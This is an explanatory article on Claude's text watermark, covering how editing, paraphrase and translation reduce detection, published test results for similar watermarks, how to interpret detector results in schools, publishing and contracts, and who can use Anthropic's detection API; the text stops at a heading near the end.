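Aaronson suggested that a detector could in principle go through a long text and pick out the parts that probably came from the model. But every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing four separate sections of a human-written essay, each at a false positive rate of 1%, gives nearly a 4% chance that at least one will be flagged by mistake. Delbianco and colleagues therefore want whoever runs the check to choose a correction for repeated tests in advance.

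### Paraphrase and translation

Anthropic acknowledges that no score survives if a person replaces every word. But the watermark becomes undetectable well before that point. Most paraphrases keep some of the original words, but with H = 4 these help the detector only in unchanged runs of at least five tokens. Twelve unchanged words, each in a different sentence, therefore contribute no intact scores, compared with eight from an unbroken run of 12 tokens.

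Anthropic's help page is therefore a better guide than the post, because it lists heavy editing and paraphrase as reasons a watermark may be missed and doesn't say every word must change. Similarly, Google DeepMind (2024) says SynthID's watermark survives a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether text still counts as AI-generated after a complete rewrite. That is a fair point if a person rewrote it, but text rewritten by another company's model is still AI-generated, even though Claude's watermark is gone. Aaronson acknowledged in 2022 that his method could not detect text that another AI had paraphrased.

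Translation by a person or another company's software replaces practically every token, so by the formula no signal remains. A few scores may survive where the translator keeps a long name, a web address or a quotation in the original language, but these are mostly forced words, which carry little signal. Anthropic lists translation among the reasons for a missed watermark. Translating the text back doesn't restore the watermark, because the second translator also chooses words without the key. If Claude does the translation, the new text carries a new watermark.

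## How well do watermarks survive in tests?

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor any organisation in the private preview appears to have published a detection rate for edited Claude text. Stellman (2026) pointed out in November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people can't measure one themselves. Without the detector, outsiders also can't verify any tool that claims to remove the watermark.

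The available evidence comes from related watermarks. The most useful evidence comes from textGrain, which OpenAI announced on 5 October for text from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex.

### OpenAI's results for textGrain

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company's own tests support that description. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of unedited 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI said the detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

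Detection rates fell quickly with editing. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a China Science Daily report, gives results for texts of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. The detector caught 92% of the unedited texts, 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms (about 30 words per text), and 17% after it replaced 25%.

The 17% shouldn't be compared with the 80% for 200-token passages because it comes from 400-token texts. Shorter texts would presumably do worse after the same editing. The unedited rate of 92% is also slightly below the 95% for psychology, so the editing test probably used a different mix of texts.

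### How textGrain differs from SynthID-Text

Both methods combine a secret key with the preceding tokens, so changing a word spoils the scores of the words after it. They differ in how the key influences word choice.

textGrain has no tournament like SynthID-Text's. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, describe the steps:

1. The software uses the key and the context tokens to sort the model's vocabulary into blocks.
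2. It fills a table with pseudorandom values, with one row for each block, and the key selects a column.
3. Blocks with high values in that column get a larger share of the probability, and blocks with low values get a smaller one. Across all the columns, each block keeps its ordinary probability.
4. The software draws a block, and then a word within it, using ordinary randomness.

A fixed budget limits how far step 3 can shift the odds. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained this to 樊 with a sentence that begins "The weather today is very". Suppose the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half might lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%. Even someone who knows the key can't be certain which word will come next.

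OpenAI sets the budget in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. A 50/50 choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example reduces entropy by about 12%. SynthID-Text has no such budget, and its strength depends mainly on the number of tournament layers.

The detector looks up the table value for each token and converts it to a number Y that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the text has no watermark. It then adds up the results:

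score = sum of −ln(1 − Y)

Unwatermarked text averages 1 per token, and watermarked text averages more.

OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", including SynthID, but Rijo notes that it gave no figures for the comparison. Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta on a rival watermark, ran their own comparison. OpenAI has not released the code for textGrain, so they rebuilt it from the technical report. They tuned the watermarks to leave the model's answers equally varied and tested them on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors for textGrain and SynthID-Text each caught 89% of unedited 200-token answers.

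OpenAI's editing results are a reasonable first guess at how well SynthID-Text would survive editing with a context of the same length, because the two watermarks are about equally strong before editing and depend on context tokens in the same way.

### Does the survival formula predict the fall?

The formula in the previous section gives the share of scores that survives editing as (1 − p)^(H + 1), where p is the share of tokens replaced and H is the number of context tokens. Press reports of OpenAI's test don't give H, so the table shows results for two values. It treats replaced words as replaced tokens.

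| Words replaced | OpenAI's result | Formula, H = 2, equal texts | Formula, H = 4, equal texts | Formula, H = 4, varied texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 65% | 45% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% | 23% | 7% | 13% |

The "equal texts" columns are based on the assumption that every text starts with the same signal strength, about 3.7 standard deviations above chance. On that assumption, the predicted fall for a four-token context is much steeper than the one OpenAI found, and the prediction for a two-token context is closer.

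But the watermark signal is stronger in some texts than in others, even before editing. An opinion piece might score 7 standard deviations above chance and a list of facts only 2. Light editing pushes the weakest texts below the threshold and leaves the strongest well above it, so the detection rate falls more slowly than it would if every text started at the average. In the last column, the starting signals vary around an average of 4.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With this variation, a context of four tokens fits about as well as a context of two did without it.

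Sander and colleagues provide a better check because they report their context length of three tokens. They replaced random words in 200-token answers and measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For their version of textGrain, detection fell from 91% to 63% after 10% of the words changed and to 24% after 20%. The formula predicts 43% and 10% with equal texts, which is far too low, but 65% and 24% with the same variation between texts as before.

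The formula therefore seems to describe the loss of signal well, but to convert that loss into a detection rate, we also need to know how much signal strength varies between texts. In the previous section's example, replacing 10% of the tokens cut the detection rate from 96% to 51%. That drop is right for a text of exactly that strength, but the rate would probably fall more gradually across a real collection of texts.

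OpenAI's figures aren't enough to determine textGrain's context length, because a short context with similar texts and a longer one with varied texts give nearly the same results. The type of edit adds more uncertainty, because OpenAI replaced words with synonyms. The replaced words therefore had good alternatives, and such words carry more of the signal than average.

### Rewriting by another model

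Sander and colleagues also had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, paraphrase the 200-token answers. Detection of textGrain fell from 91% to 5%, and detection of the three other watermarks in the editing test was between 3% and 7%. They consider this normal for watermarks that work token by token. SynthID-Text wasn't in the test, but it also works token by token, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

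A rate of 5% is still 50 times the false positive rate, so the paraphrases kept some of the watermark. If the texts varied as much as in the calculation above, about a quarter of the signal survived. A paraphrased text would then have to be roughly 16 times as long as the original, or more than 3,000 tokens, to be as detectable.

Some older results look more encouraging. In 2023 experiments, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find a green-list watermark after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A green-list watermark raises the probability of a set of words chosen with the key. It changes the model's word probabilities even when averaged over all keys, and Sander and colleagues describe it as trading quality for detectability.

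In the same experiments, GPT-3.5 and specialised paraphrasing models rewrote watermarked text. At 200 tokens, the detector still had an AUC above 0.85, meaning a random watermarked text would score higher than a random unwatermarked one more than 85% of the time. An AUC of 0.85 is compatible with a detection rate of 5%. If the scores follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a detection rate of about 20% at a 1% false positive rate, and about 5% at 0.1%.

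The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI confirmed in August 2024 that it had built a watermark detector, years after Aaronson's prototype. OpenAI said the detector worked well after minor changes "such as paraphrasing" but worked poorly after translation or rewriting by another AI model, and called it "trivial" to get around. OpenAI probably used "paraphrasing" to mean rewording a phrase here and there, whereas Sander and colleagues used it for a rewrite by another model, which OpenAI had already listed as a weakness.

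OpenAI still warns that translation can cause the detector to miss a watermark, as 樊 reports.

### The European Commission's study

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) nevertheless counts watermarking among the robust techniques. Puccetti, of Italy's National Research Council, reviewed the existing research for the European Commission, to help it apply Article 50 of the AI Act. Puccetti finished the manuscript in January, before OpenAI released textGrain and before Claude had a watermark.

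The study compares watermarking with four alternatives: structural marking, metadata, logging (the provider keeps records of its output) and style-based detection. It uses five criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How well the technique tells AI text from human text |
| Robustness | How mature the technique is and how well it withstands editing |
| Reliability | How consistently it works across kinds of text, and how hard the mark is to forge |
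| Accessibility | How easily people can check a text and understand the result |
| Interoperability | Whether one detection system could work for every provider |

Puccetti concludes that the approaches come close to meeting each criterion individually, but none meets them all. Techniques that survive editing are open to forgery, because someone can change what a text says and leave the mark in place, making harmful content appear to come from the provider. Signed metadata and other techniques that resist forgery are easy to remove. Combining a watermark with metadata helps, but a forger can still strip the metadata and then edit the text.

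This favourable view of watermarking is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's results given how the study defines robustness. Its definition includes maturity as well as resistance to editing, and the comparison is partly with metadata, which is lost when someone copies the text into another window. A watermark can be much more durable than metadata and still fail after a full rewrite. The study is useful for understanding the trade-offs between techniques, but it doesn't provide a detection rate that could be applied to Claude.

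### Why results differ before anyone edits

How much editing a watermark can survive depends on its initial strength, which varies widely with the subject of the text. Sander and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B solve competition mathematics problems and checked the first 2,048 tokens of each answer at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even before any editing, their detector found SynthID-Text in only 19% of the answers and textGrain in at most 38%.

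In their tests on short Python solutions, the detector caught 50% of SynthID-Text answers within the first 256 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1%. Nemecek and colleagues found near-chance detection for SynthID-Text on computer code, so a single figure for code would be misleading.

Speculative decoding, which many providers use to save time, can also make a watermark harder to detect. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. When the large model rejects a token, it supplies a replacement. The version of SynthID-Text that Sander and colleagues tested watermarks these replacements with a second key. The detector has no record of which key applies to which token, so mixing the two sets of scores weakens the signal.

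With speculative decoding, the detection rate for SynthID-Text on unedited 200-token answers fell from 89% to 50%. The rate for textGrain fell to 67%, or to 84% with OpenAI's own procedure, which slows generation slightly. Outsiders don't know whether speculative decoding also makes Claude's watermark harder to detect.

### Better detectors for the same text

A provider can sometimes improve detection without changing the watermark. A plain detector gives all tokens equal weight because it has no measure of how much choice the model had at each one. Sander and colleagues measured this by running each text back through the model that wrote it, then gave the more predictable tokens less weight. For SynthID-Text, this raised detection of unedited 100-token answers from 54% to 72%, and of 200-token answers from 92% to 98%.

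This method needs more computation, since a language model has to read every text the detector checks, but it works on text that already exists. If Anthropic adopted something similar, its detector could find the watermark in documents where it would have missed it before, including edited ones.

There are limits to what any detector can recover. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out mathematically how much of a watermark can disappear before no test could find it. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) of the positions still carries the watermark. The chance that the model picks anything other than its most likely token is about n^(−q). Detection remains possible for long texts under these conditions:

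- textGrain with a fixed number of table columns: p + q < 1/2
- Aaronson's watermark: 2p + q < 1

In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model departs from its first choice about 2.5% of the time (q = 0.4), textGrain needs about 40% of the positions to keep their watermark, while Aaronson's method needs about 6%. These figures ignore constants that the theory leaves open. The two minimums are the same when the model has plenty of choice (q = 0), so textGrain's disadvantage applies to predictable text, where watermarks are hard to detect anyway.

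Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that adding up the scores, as OpenAI's detector does, is not the most efficient test. For a fixed share of edited tokens, its rate of missed watermarks falls more slowly with text length than it could, and they propose a test whose rate falls as fast as possible. Their results apply to very long texts and don't cover SynthID-Text, so they don't show how much Anthropic would gain from a different test on a page of edited prose.

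### What carries over to Claude

The general pattern probably applies to Claude, because its watermark belongs to the same family and depends on context tokens. A rewrite by another company's model should therefore make the watermark undetectable in most texts of a few hundred tokens.

OpenAI's 17% depends on textGrain's context length, the texts tested and the detector's threshold. Any of these could be different for Claude, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to its watermark.

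The share of edited texts that Claude's detector catches could vary widely depending on the watermark's context length alone. Suppose the detector also caught 92% of unedited 400-token texts at a 1% false positive rate, and the texts varied as much as in the calculation above. After somebody replaced 10% of the tokens, it would still catch about 85% of the texts if the watermark used one context token, but only about 10% if it used 14, the upper limit that Desyatirikov's test suggested.

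An organisation in the private preview could narrow this range without learning the key or the settings. It would need to generate a few hundred texts with Claude, edit them in controlled ways, and run them through the detector along with a similar number of human-written texts.

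## What does a positive or negative result prove?

A positive result is evidence that Claude chose at least some of the words in a text. Anthropic says it means Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point", and that the watermark can't be used to distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A negative result means only that the detector didn't find enough of the pattern, which can happen with text from a person, another company's AI or Claude itself.

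The detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude rewrote because it only has the finished text. The software picks each new word the same way whether Claude starts from a one-line request or a person's 2,000-word draft, and the word's scores don't depend on whose idea it expresses.

If the detector reports a 95% probability, that is the probability that Claude was involved, not the share of the words it wrote. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, suggests that the strength of the watermark might also be used to infer how much Claude contributed. The score does rise with Claude's share of the text, but it also depends on length, subject and later editing. In the one-layer example from the earlier sections, a score 2.0 standard deviations above chance could come from any of these texts:

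- 400 tokens, half of them Claude's
- 100 tokens, all of them Claude's
- 400 tokens, all of them Claude's, on a subject that left it little choice of words

A positive result doesn't show who used Claude or when. An author may write a manuscript without AI, and a copy editor may then run it through Claude. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) notes that quoted Claude text could carry the watermark into another document, so an article that openly quotes a long answer from Claude might test positive.

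The watermark doesn't settle who owns a text either. Bergmann quotes the head of the AI company Writer, who claimed that the watermark "effectively treats all Claude-generated content as belonging to Anthropic". Bergmann replies that neither US nor EU law accepts an AI as an author. That doesn't fully answer the claim, because a company could still try to obtain rights through its contract with users. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't change users' rights under its terms or who is legally responsible for a text.

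*Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) compares the watermark to a car's registration, because the registered keeper may not have been driving when an accident happened.

### When Claude works on a person's text

When Claude returns a proofread text, it writes out the whole text, including the words it didn't change. It has almost no choice about those words, so they carry no more signal than "Mathematica" in the Newton example. Only the corrections can carry the watermark, and a spelling mistake usually has just one right correction.

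The table applies the one-layer example to a 400-token text, with a false positive rate of 1%. It assumes that Claude had a 72/28 choice for the share of tokens shown and that the other tokens score at chance. The tasks are rough illustrations.

| Tokens Claude freely chose | Possible task | Standard deviations above chance | Chance of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude wasn't involved | 0 | 1% |
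| 5% | Correcting grammar | 0.2 | 2% |
| 25% | Polishing the style | 1.0 | 9% |
| 50% | Rewriting half the text | 2.0 | 37% |
| 100% | Rewriting or writing all of it | 4.0 | 96% |

A page that Claude only proofread is hardly more likely to test positive than a page it never saw, but a page it completely rewrote is as likely to test positive as one it wrote from scratch.

In longer texts, small amounts of evidence add up. If Claude had a real choice in 5% of the tokens in a 40,000-token dissertation (roughly 30,000 words), the score would be 2.0 standard deviations above chance, and the detector would flag the dissertation about 37% of the time. At 10%, the detector would flag it about 96% of the time. At 1%, which may be more realistic for pure grammar correction, the detector would flag it 3% of the time.

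A summary by Claude is mostly in Claude's words, even though the facts come from someone else. But summaries are often short. In the same example, the detector would catch 37% of 100-token summaries and 70% of 200-token ones, and fewer if they repeat many names and figures from the original.

If someone writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation also carries the watermark because Claude chose the English words, even though every argument may be the writer's own. The signal is probably somewhat weaker than in an essay Claude writes freely, because the original limits which words Claude can use.

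### Why a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text

The text may come from another company's AI, which Anthropic's key can't detect, or from a Claude model or setting without reliable marking.

A negative result may mean that the text is too short for a detectable watermark, or that later editing made the watermark too weak to find. The EU Code of Practice exempts free-form text under 200 tokens from watermarking. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* reports that the Code's drafters expect that cutoff to fall as methods improve.

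People who want to hide their use of AI can exploit these gaps by switching to another model, rewording the text or running an open model that has no watermark. Edwards expects ordinary users to go along with automatic marking and unscrupulous ones to evade it. A negative result is therefore least informative about the people a checker is most likely to worry about, and positive results will come disproportionately from people who weren't trying to hide anything.

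### An example with 1,000 essays

The chance that a flagged text came from Claude depends on the share of checked texts that came from Claude, as well as on the detection rate and the false positive rate.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 written by Claude and 900 written without Claude. Anthropic hasn't published rates for its detector, so this example uses two detection rates that Rijo reported for OpenAI's textGrain: 80% for unedited 200-token passages, and 17% after OpenAI replaced a quarter of the words in its test texts. The false positive rate is 1%. Claude's real rates could be quite different.

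| Result | 80% detection | 17% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude essays flagged | 80 | 17 |
| Other essays flagged by mistake | 9 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 65% |
| Claude essays that pass | 20 | 83 |
| Claude's share of the essays that pass | 2% | 9% |

The 1% false positive rate applies to the 900 essays written without Claude, so the detector wrongly flags nine of them in both cases. Editing reduces the number of correct flags but not the number of false ones, so a flag becomes less reliable. At 17% detection, about one flag in three is wrong.

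A negative result can mean little if students edited their essays as heavily as in the last row. Claude wrote 10% of all the essays, and it still wrote about 9% of those that test negative.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the essays Claude wrote. If Claude had written only 10 of the 1,000, a detector that catches 80% of Claude's essays would flag eight of them and about ten essays Claude didn't write, so most flags would be wrong. If a teacher checked only essays that already looked suspicious, and Claude had written half of those, about 99% of flags would be right. A positive result is therefore much more likely to be correct when the essay was already under suspicion than when it comes from screening everyone.

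A stricter threshold would falsely flag fewer students but miss more Claude essays. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector that catches 80% of Claude essays at a 1% false positive rate would catch about 53% at 0.1%. It would then flag 53 essays correctly and about one falsely.

False positives from a watermark detector have a different cause from those of a style-based detector. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark by accident. A student who often uses the same words as Claude should therefore be no more likely than anyone else to be flagged by a watermark detector. Some kinds of text can still have a higher false positive rate than others, as Dao and colleagues found with Python code.

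So far, every essay in the example has been written either by Claude or without its help. Now suppose that 50 of the 900 other students wrote their essays in their first language and had Claude translate them. If translations are as easy to detect as Claude's own essays, 80% detection adds 40 flags, for a total of about 129. Claude was involved in 120 of the flagged essays, or 93%, but composed only 80 of them, or 62%. A better detector can't fix this, because the 40 extra flags are correct about Claude's involvement, and the school wants to know who composed the essays.

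### The dispute over assisted writing

Critics argue that Anthropic marks text that the AI Act deliberately leaves out. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't require marking when a system only assists with standard editing, but Anthropic applies the watermark anyway. Stan says this happens because a watermark applied at the level of the model "cannot distinguish a full draft from a comma".

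In its July guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. Editing that changes the text's meaning, style or intent goes beyond this. A separate exception covers systems that don't substantially alter the user's input. The guidelines list translation among the exempt examples, whereas the May 2026 draft, according to the law firm Covington, treated AI translations as a substantive change that needed marking.

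The table compares the Commission's examples with what the mechanism implies for Claude.

| What Claude does | Does Article 50(2) require a mark? | Is the watermark likely to be detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and spelling | No | Rarely, except perhaps in very long texts |
| Makes minor improvements to style | No | Sometimes, depending on length |
| Translates | No | Yes, if the text is long enough |
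| Summarises | Yes | Yes, if the summary is long enough |
| Rewrites the style, structure and meaning | Yes | Yes, if the text is long enough |

Anthropic replied that light corrections leave the watermark little to attach to, which is right for an ordinary email or a page of prose. A few corrected commas would almost never make an email test positive, despite the headline on Stan's article, "Your proofread email gets one".

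The critics have a better case on translation, because a translated text can carry a full watermark even though the Commission exempts translation. As Search Engine Journal rightly concludes, a match doesn't show that the law required a mark. Style polishing falls in between, because many small improvements can add up to a detectable signal in a long document. Claude may also change more than the user wanted. If it rephrases whole sentences during a grammar check, it leaves more of the watermark.

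Text that is exempt from the duty to add a watermark can still legally have one. Edwards argues that an exemption is not a ban, and that banning watermarks on all text that isn't wholly AI-generated would make Article 50(2) nearly useless. The guidelines also say that text mixing AI and human material can fall under the marking duty.

A practical reason to mark translations as well is that anyone could otherwise get an English essay without a watermark by having Claude write it in French and then translate it.

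Much of the anger about the watermark is over what readers will assume. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* quotes a Reddit user who said they supplied "the instructions, context, decisions, and countless refinements" and considered Claude just the tool. Another user replied that the only reason to object to watermarks is to lie to people. But some people would openly say that Claude translated their work and still not want anyone to conclude that Claude wrote it.

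Bergmann considers the fear of public shaming misguided because readers can't see the watermark. That gives writers some protection while few people can run the detector, but it doesn't help someone whose school or publisher can. Edwards puts more blame on readers' assumptions than on Anthropic, and advises people not to use Claude for any part of their work if a Claude watermark would destroy their reputation.

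### What this means for schools

A school first has to decide which uses of Claude it forbids. If students may use it for translation or language help, a positive result doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. Even if the school bans AI completely, a positive result alone can't show whether a student had Claude write the essay or improve the English.

False positives also accumulate over a school year. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and the results are independent, a student who never uses Claude and submits ten essays has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag. A school that flags students automatically would therefore accuse many innocent students.

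A positive result is a reasonable basis for asking a student questions. The student's notes, earlier drafts and ability to explain the argument are better evidence of who did the work. A negative result shouldn't end an inquiry that began for other good reasons, since the student may have used ChatGPT or reworded Claude's text.

### What this means for publishers

Publishers can't use the detector to decide whether they must tell readers about AI, because that duty depends on the topic and on whether a responsible person properly reviewed the text. Barnes & Thornburg says that a grammar check doesn't count as such a review and that an undocumented review is hard to rely on if anyone asks. Either test result is possible whether or not an article needs a label. The firm thinks the invisible watermark probably can't replace a required label.

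A publisher that wants to know how an author worked should test the file the author delivered, before its staff or software process it. Otherwise, a positive result may come from the publisher's own use of Claude.

A watermark also doesn't show whether a text is accurate or lawful. The European Commission says marks and labels should not influence decisions about whether content is illegal. But Edwards worries that automated moderation systems will start to treat a watermark, or the lack of one, as a sign that content is deceptive.

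### What this means for contracts that forbid AI

The value of a positive result depends on the contract's wording. If a writer promised not to use AI at all, evidence that Claude processed the text is directly relevant, although it doesn't show that the writer was the person who used Claude. If the contract forbids only "AI-generated text", the writer can reply that Claude translated or edited a human draft, and a positive result can't disprove that. A contract that separately covers drafting, rewriting, translation and proofreading would avoid much of this argument.

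A negative result can't prove that a writer kept a promise not to use AI. Search Engine Journal expects clients, universities and marketplaces to start asking for proof that work is human-made before anyone has a clear way to provide it. Saved drafts and a document's edit history would be better evidence, though people can fake those too.

Edwards expects lawyers to cite watermark-removal tools to cast doubt on watermarks as proof, and to interpret a missing watermark in whichever way suits their client. Forgery is another reason for caution, since researchers have put watermarks other than Claude's on text that the watermarked model didn't write.

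## Who can run the detector today?

Only organisations that Anthropic has admitted to its private preview can run the detector. Anthropic's help page, as of 13 November 2026, offers access to eligible organisations: regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Enterprises can also use it if they have to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Others can register interest through an online form, and Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

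The detector is an API, so an approved organisation's software sends Anthropic a text and gets a result back. The organisation doesn't need the key, but it has to share the text with Anthropic. Opace, a digital agency in Birmingham that compared the AI companies' public statements on 30 October, also notes that Anthropic does the checking.

### How the offer changed

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic offered |
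|---|---|
| 10 August | Help for "users and other third parties" to detect Claude's marks, with details to follow |
| 14 August | A detection API "soon" |
| 1 September | A private preview of the API |
| 13 November | The preview, open to eligible organisations and to enterprises that need to check their own Claude output |

The promise in the first row comes from the original version of Anthropic's help page, which PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* dates to 10 August. The promise covered both kinds of mark. Anthropic has since given ordinary users a free tool for Content Credentials, but none for the text watermark.

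On 14 August, Anthropic was still working out the details of the API. The preview opened about two and a half weeks later, alongside the first watermarked models. Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026), a repost of a summary from The Decoder, reported the opening on 2 September.

Businesses may have been eligible to use the detector from the start. Little (2026) wrote in *You Used to Be the Detector* on 9 September that organisations subject to Article 50 were using the API. An undated summary by Switas, another agency, also includes companies that need the detector for EU compliance.

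### Who counts as eligible

The words "such as" precede Anthropic's November list of eligible organisations, so the list may be incomplete. A library or professional association might qualify without appearing on it.

It is less clear whether a person can qualify without an employer or institution. "Independent researchers" could include someone who works alone, but Anthropic lists them as an example of eligible organisations, and "independent" may just mean independent of Anthropic. Freelance journalists and fact-checkers face the same uncertainty.

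Anthropic's list attaches "EU" only to civil society groups, so read literally it includes a newspaper in Canada or a university in Brazil, but not an American charity. But Anthropic also described access in November as something EU law requires, and that law may not oblige it to admit organisations elsewhere. Anthropic hasn't said how it treats applications from outside the EU, so a newsroom there would have to apply to find out.

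For businesses, where the head office is probably matters less, because the AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU that offer AI systems there. This is why it applies to Anthropic, an American company. A firm in Singapore whose Claude-based chatbot serves customers in France could therefore have the kind of legal need Anthropic describes.

The business route covers only a company's own Claude output. A bank couldn't use it to screen job applications, or a marketing firm to check whether a freelancer had used Claude. Anthropic would probably have to enforce this limit through its terms of use. It says the watermark contains nothing that identifies an organisation, so the detector alone can't tell one customer's Claude text from another's.

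### What this means for different users

The middle column gives Anthropic's stated position, and the last column gives the likely consequence.

| User | What Anthropic states | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Students are not on the list | Can't check any text, including their own |
| Teacher acting alone | Educational organisations are eligible | Needs the school or university to apply |
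| Freelance writer | Freelancers are not on the list | Can't check their own work or rebut a client's result |
| Editor at a news outlet | Media are eligible | Can run checks if the outlet applies and Anthropic approves it |
| University | Educational organisations are eligible | Can apply, though the outcome is less certain outside the EU |
| Company that builds on Claude | Enterprises that need to check their own Claude output can do so | Needs a compliance reason, and Anthropic may still refuse |

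A student who had permission to translate an essay with Claude can't check beforehand whether the translation would test positive, although the university might be able to. A student accused because of a "Claude watermark" should ask whether the result came from Anthropic's detection API.

A teacher without access to the detector can still ask students how they worked. In *A watermark is not proof*, akesha suggests building disclosure into the assignment, so that students have a legitimate way to say which tool they used, what they used it for and what they changed afterwards. A student might write that Claude translated the outline and that they then rewrote the English themselves. The detector can't provide that information, even to a university with access. The article also recommends short oral or in-class exercises in which students reconstruct their reasoning.

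Anthropic's help page doesn't say whether every lecturer at an approved university could run checks, or only a central office. A positive result could still be a reason to talk to a student, although QS's *Mark my words* argues that watermarks are too fragile to really help universities. Fragility mainly makes a negative result less informative.

A news outlet may be able to test a freelance writer's article, but the writer can't check it before delivery or repeat the test afterwards. A writer who used Claude to polish a few paragraphs can't find out whether the changes are detectable. When the client is an ordinary business, probably neither side has access, because the business route doesn't cover other people's writing.

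An editor at a news outlet has one of the clearest ways to get access to the detector, but will probably have to apply through the outlet. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, for images, audio and video, limits access to active journalists and verification professionals and requires a corporate email address. Anthropic may ask for similar proof. The editor also has to decide whether the outlet can send Anthropic an unpublished article, especially if it contains confidential material.

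A company that builds on Claude can't assume that using a watermarked model fulfills its own legal duties. *Anthropic’s new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance* (Borak, 2026) reported that Anthropic's marking could help businesses meet their obligations, but Anthropic tells companies that put Claude in their products to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of them.

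Without the detector, such a company can confirm that its model is on Anthropic's list and keep a record of the sampling settings. It can't directly measure whether the watermark is still detectable after its own software has shortened the text, inserted it into a template or combined it with other material. A company whose product changes Claude's answers in these ways has a stronger reason to ask for access than one that passes them on unchanged.

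Claude Fable 5.1 wrote all of Little's article except a short introduction, and a notice above the generated text discloses this. Claude also wrote in the article that the generated text carries a watermark its readers can't check. Most readers can know that Claude wrote the text only because Little disclosed it.

### What applicants can't find out in advance

Anthropic's help page links to the request form but doesn't describe the form's questions or explain how Anthropic decides who gets access. It also doesn't give a price, terms of use or an approval time.

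The help page doesn't say how long Anthropic keeps texts submitted for detection or whether it uses them for anything else. This may be the most important omission for universities and newsrooms, because a student's essay can contain personal information and a draft news story can identify a source.

Anthropic hasn't published the format of the results. Its August post said the key can be used to answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" That suggests a probability, but the API might instead return a yes-or-no answer, or include an "uncertain" category.

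The format of the API's result affects how much a user can learn from a check. If the API gave only a yes or no, a text that barely passed the threshold would look the same as one far above it. A probability would show the difference, but to interpret it the user would need to know the assumed share of texts that Claude wrote.

### Tools that can't read the watermark

People without access can find many free tools online, some of which are labeled Claude watermark detectors. None of the tools described here has Anthropic's key, so none can test for the watermark.

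#### Anthropic's file checker

Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a free web tool that reads only Content Credentials, the signed note attached to a file. Anthropic states that the tool "does not check text". It runs in the browser, so the file stays on the user's device.

When a teacher uploads an essay, the checker looks for a Content Credential in the file and doesn't examine the wording. If a student copied an entire essay from Claude into a new document, the checker would find no credential. If it does find one, Claude may only have converted the file.

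#### Sites that look for hidden characters

GPTCleaner's *Claude Watermark Detector* looks for hidden Unicode characters, which are invisible or look like ordinary spaces. The site already offered the tool in August 2025, a year before Anthropic announced its watermark. The tool's text box is labeled "Paste Text from ChatGPT".

Claude's watermark adds no hidden characters, so a text may be watermarked even if a tool that searches for such characters finds none. Any that it does find may have come from a website or a word processor. Someone who deletes them from an essay may wrongly believe that the watermark is gone.

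#### Style-based detectors

Style-based detectors such as Pangram don't have the key either, and some have misleading names. One listed on Product Hunt is also called Claude Watermark Detector, but it examines sentence length, repetition, punctuation and other visible features. Its maker says that the tool is independent of Anthropic and that public text alone can't provide certainty.

Readers can't learn to spot the watermark by eye either, as Every points out.

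#### Demonstrations with public keys

Opace offers a browser tool that runs the published SynthID-Text calculation with three public demonstration keys. Users can load a sample text, which scores high with the key that marked it but shows no signal with the other two. The tool demonstrates how detection works, but it can't check Claude's output, because watermarked text from Claude should score close to 0.5 with all three keys, just as unmarked text would.

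Opace makes this limit clear, although its page is partly out of date. Its comparison of AI companies correctly lists Anthropic's API as in private preview, while its FAQ still describes the API as announced but not released. Stellman also provides a small interactive demonstration.

#### Asking Claude

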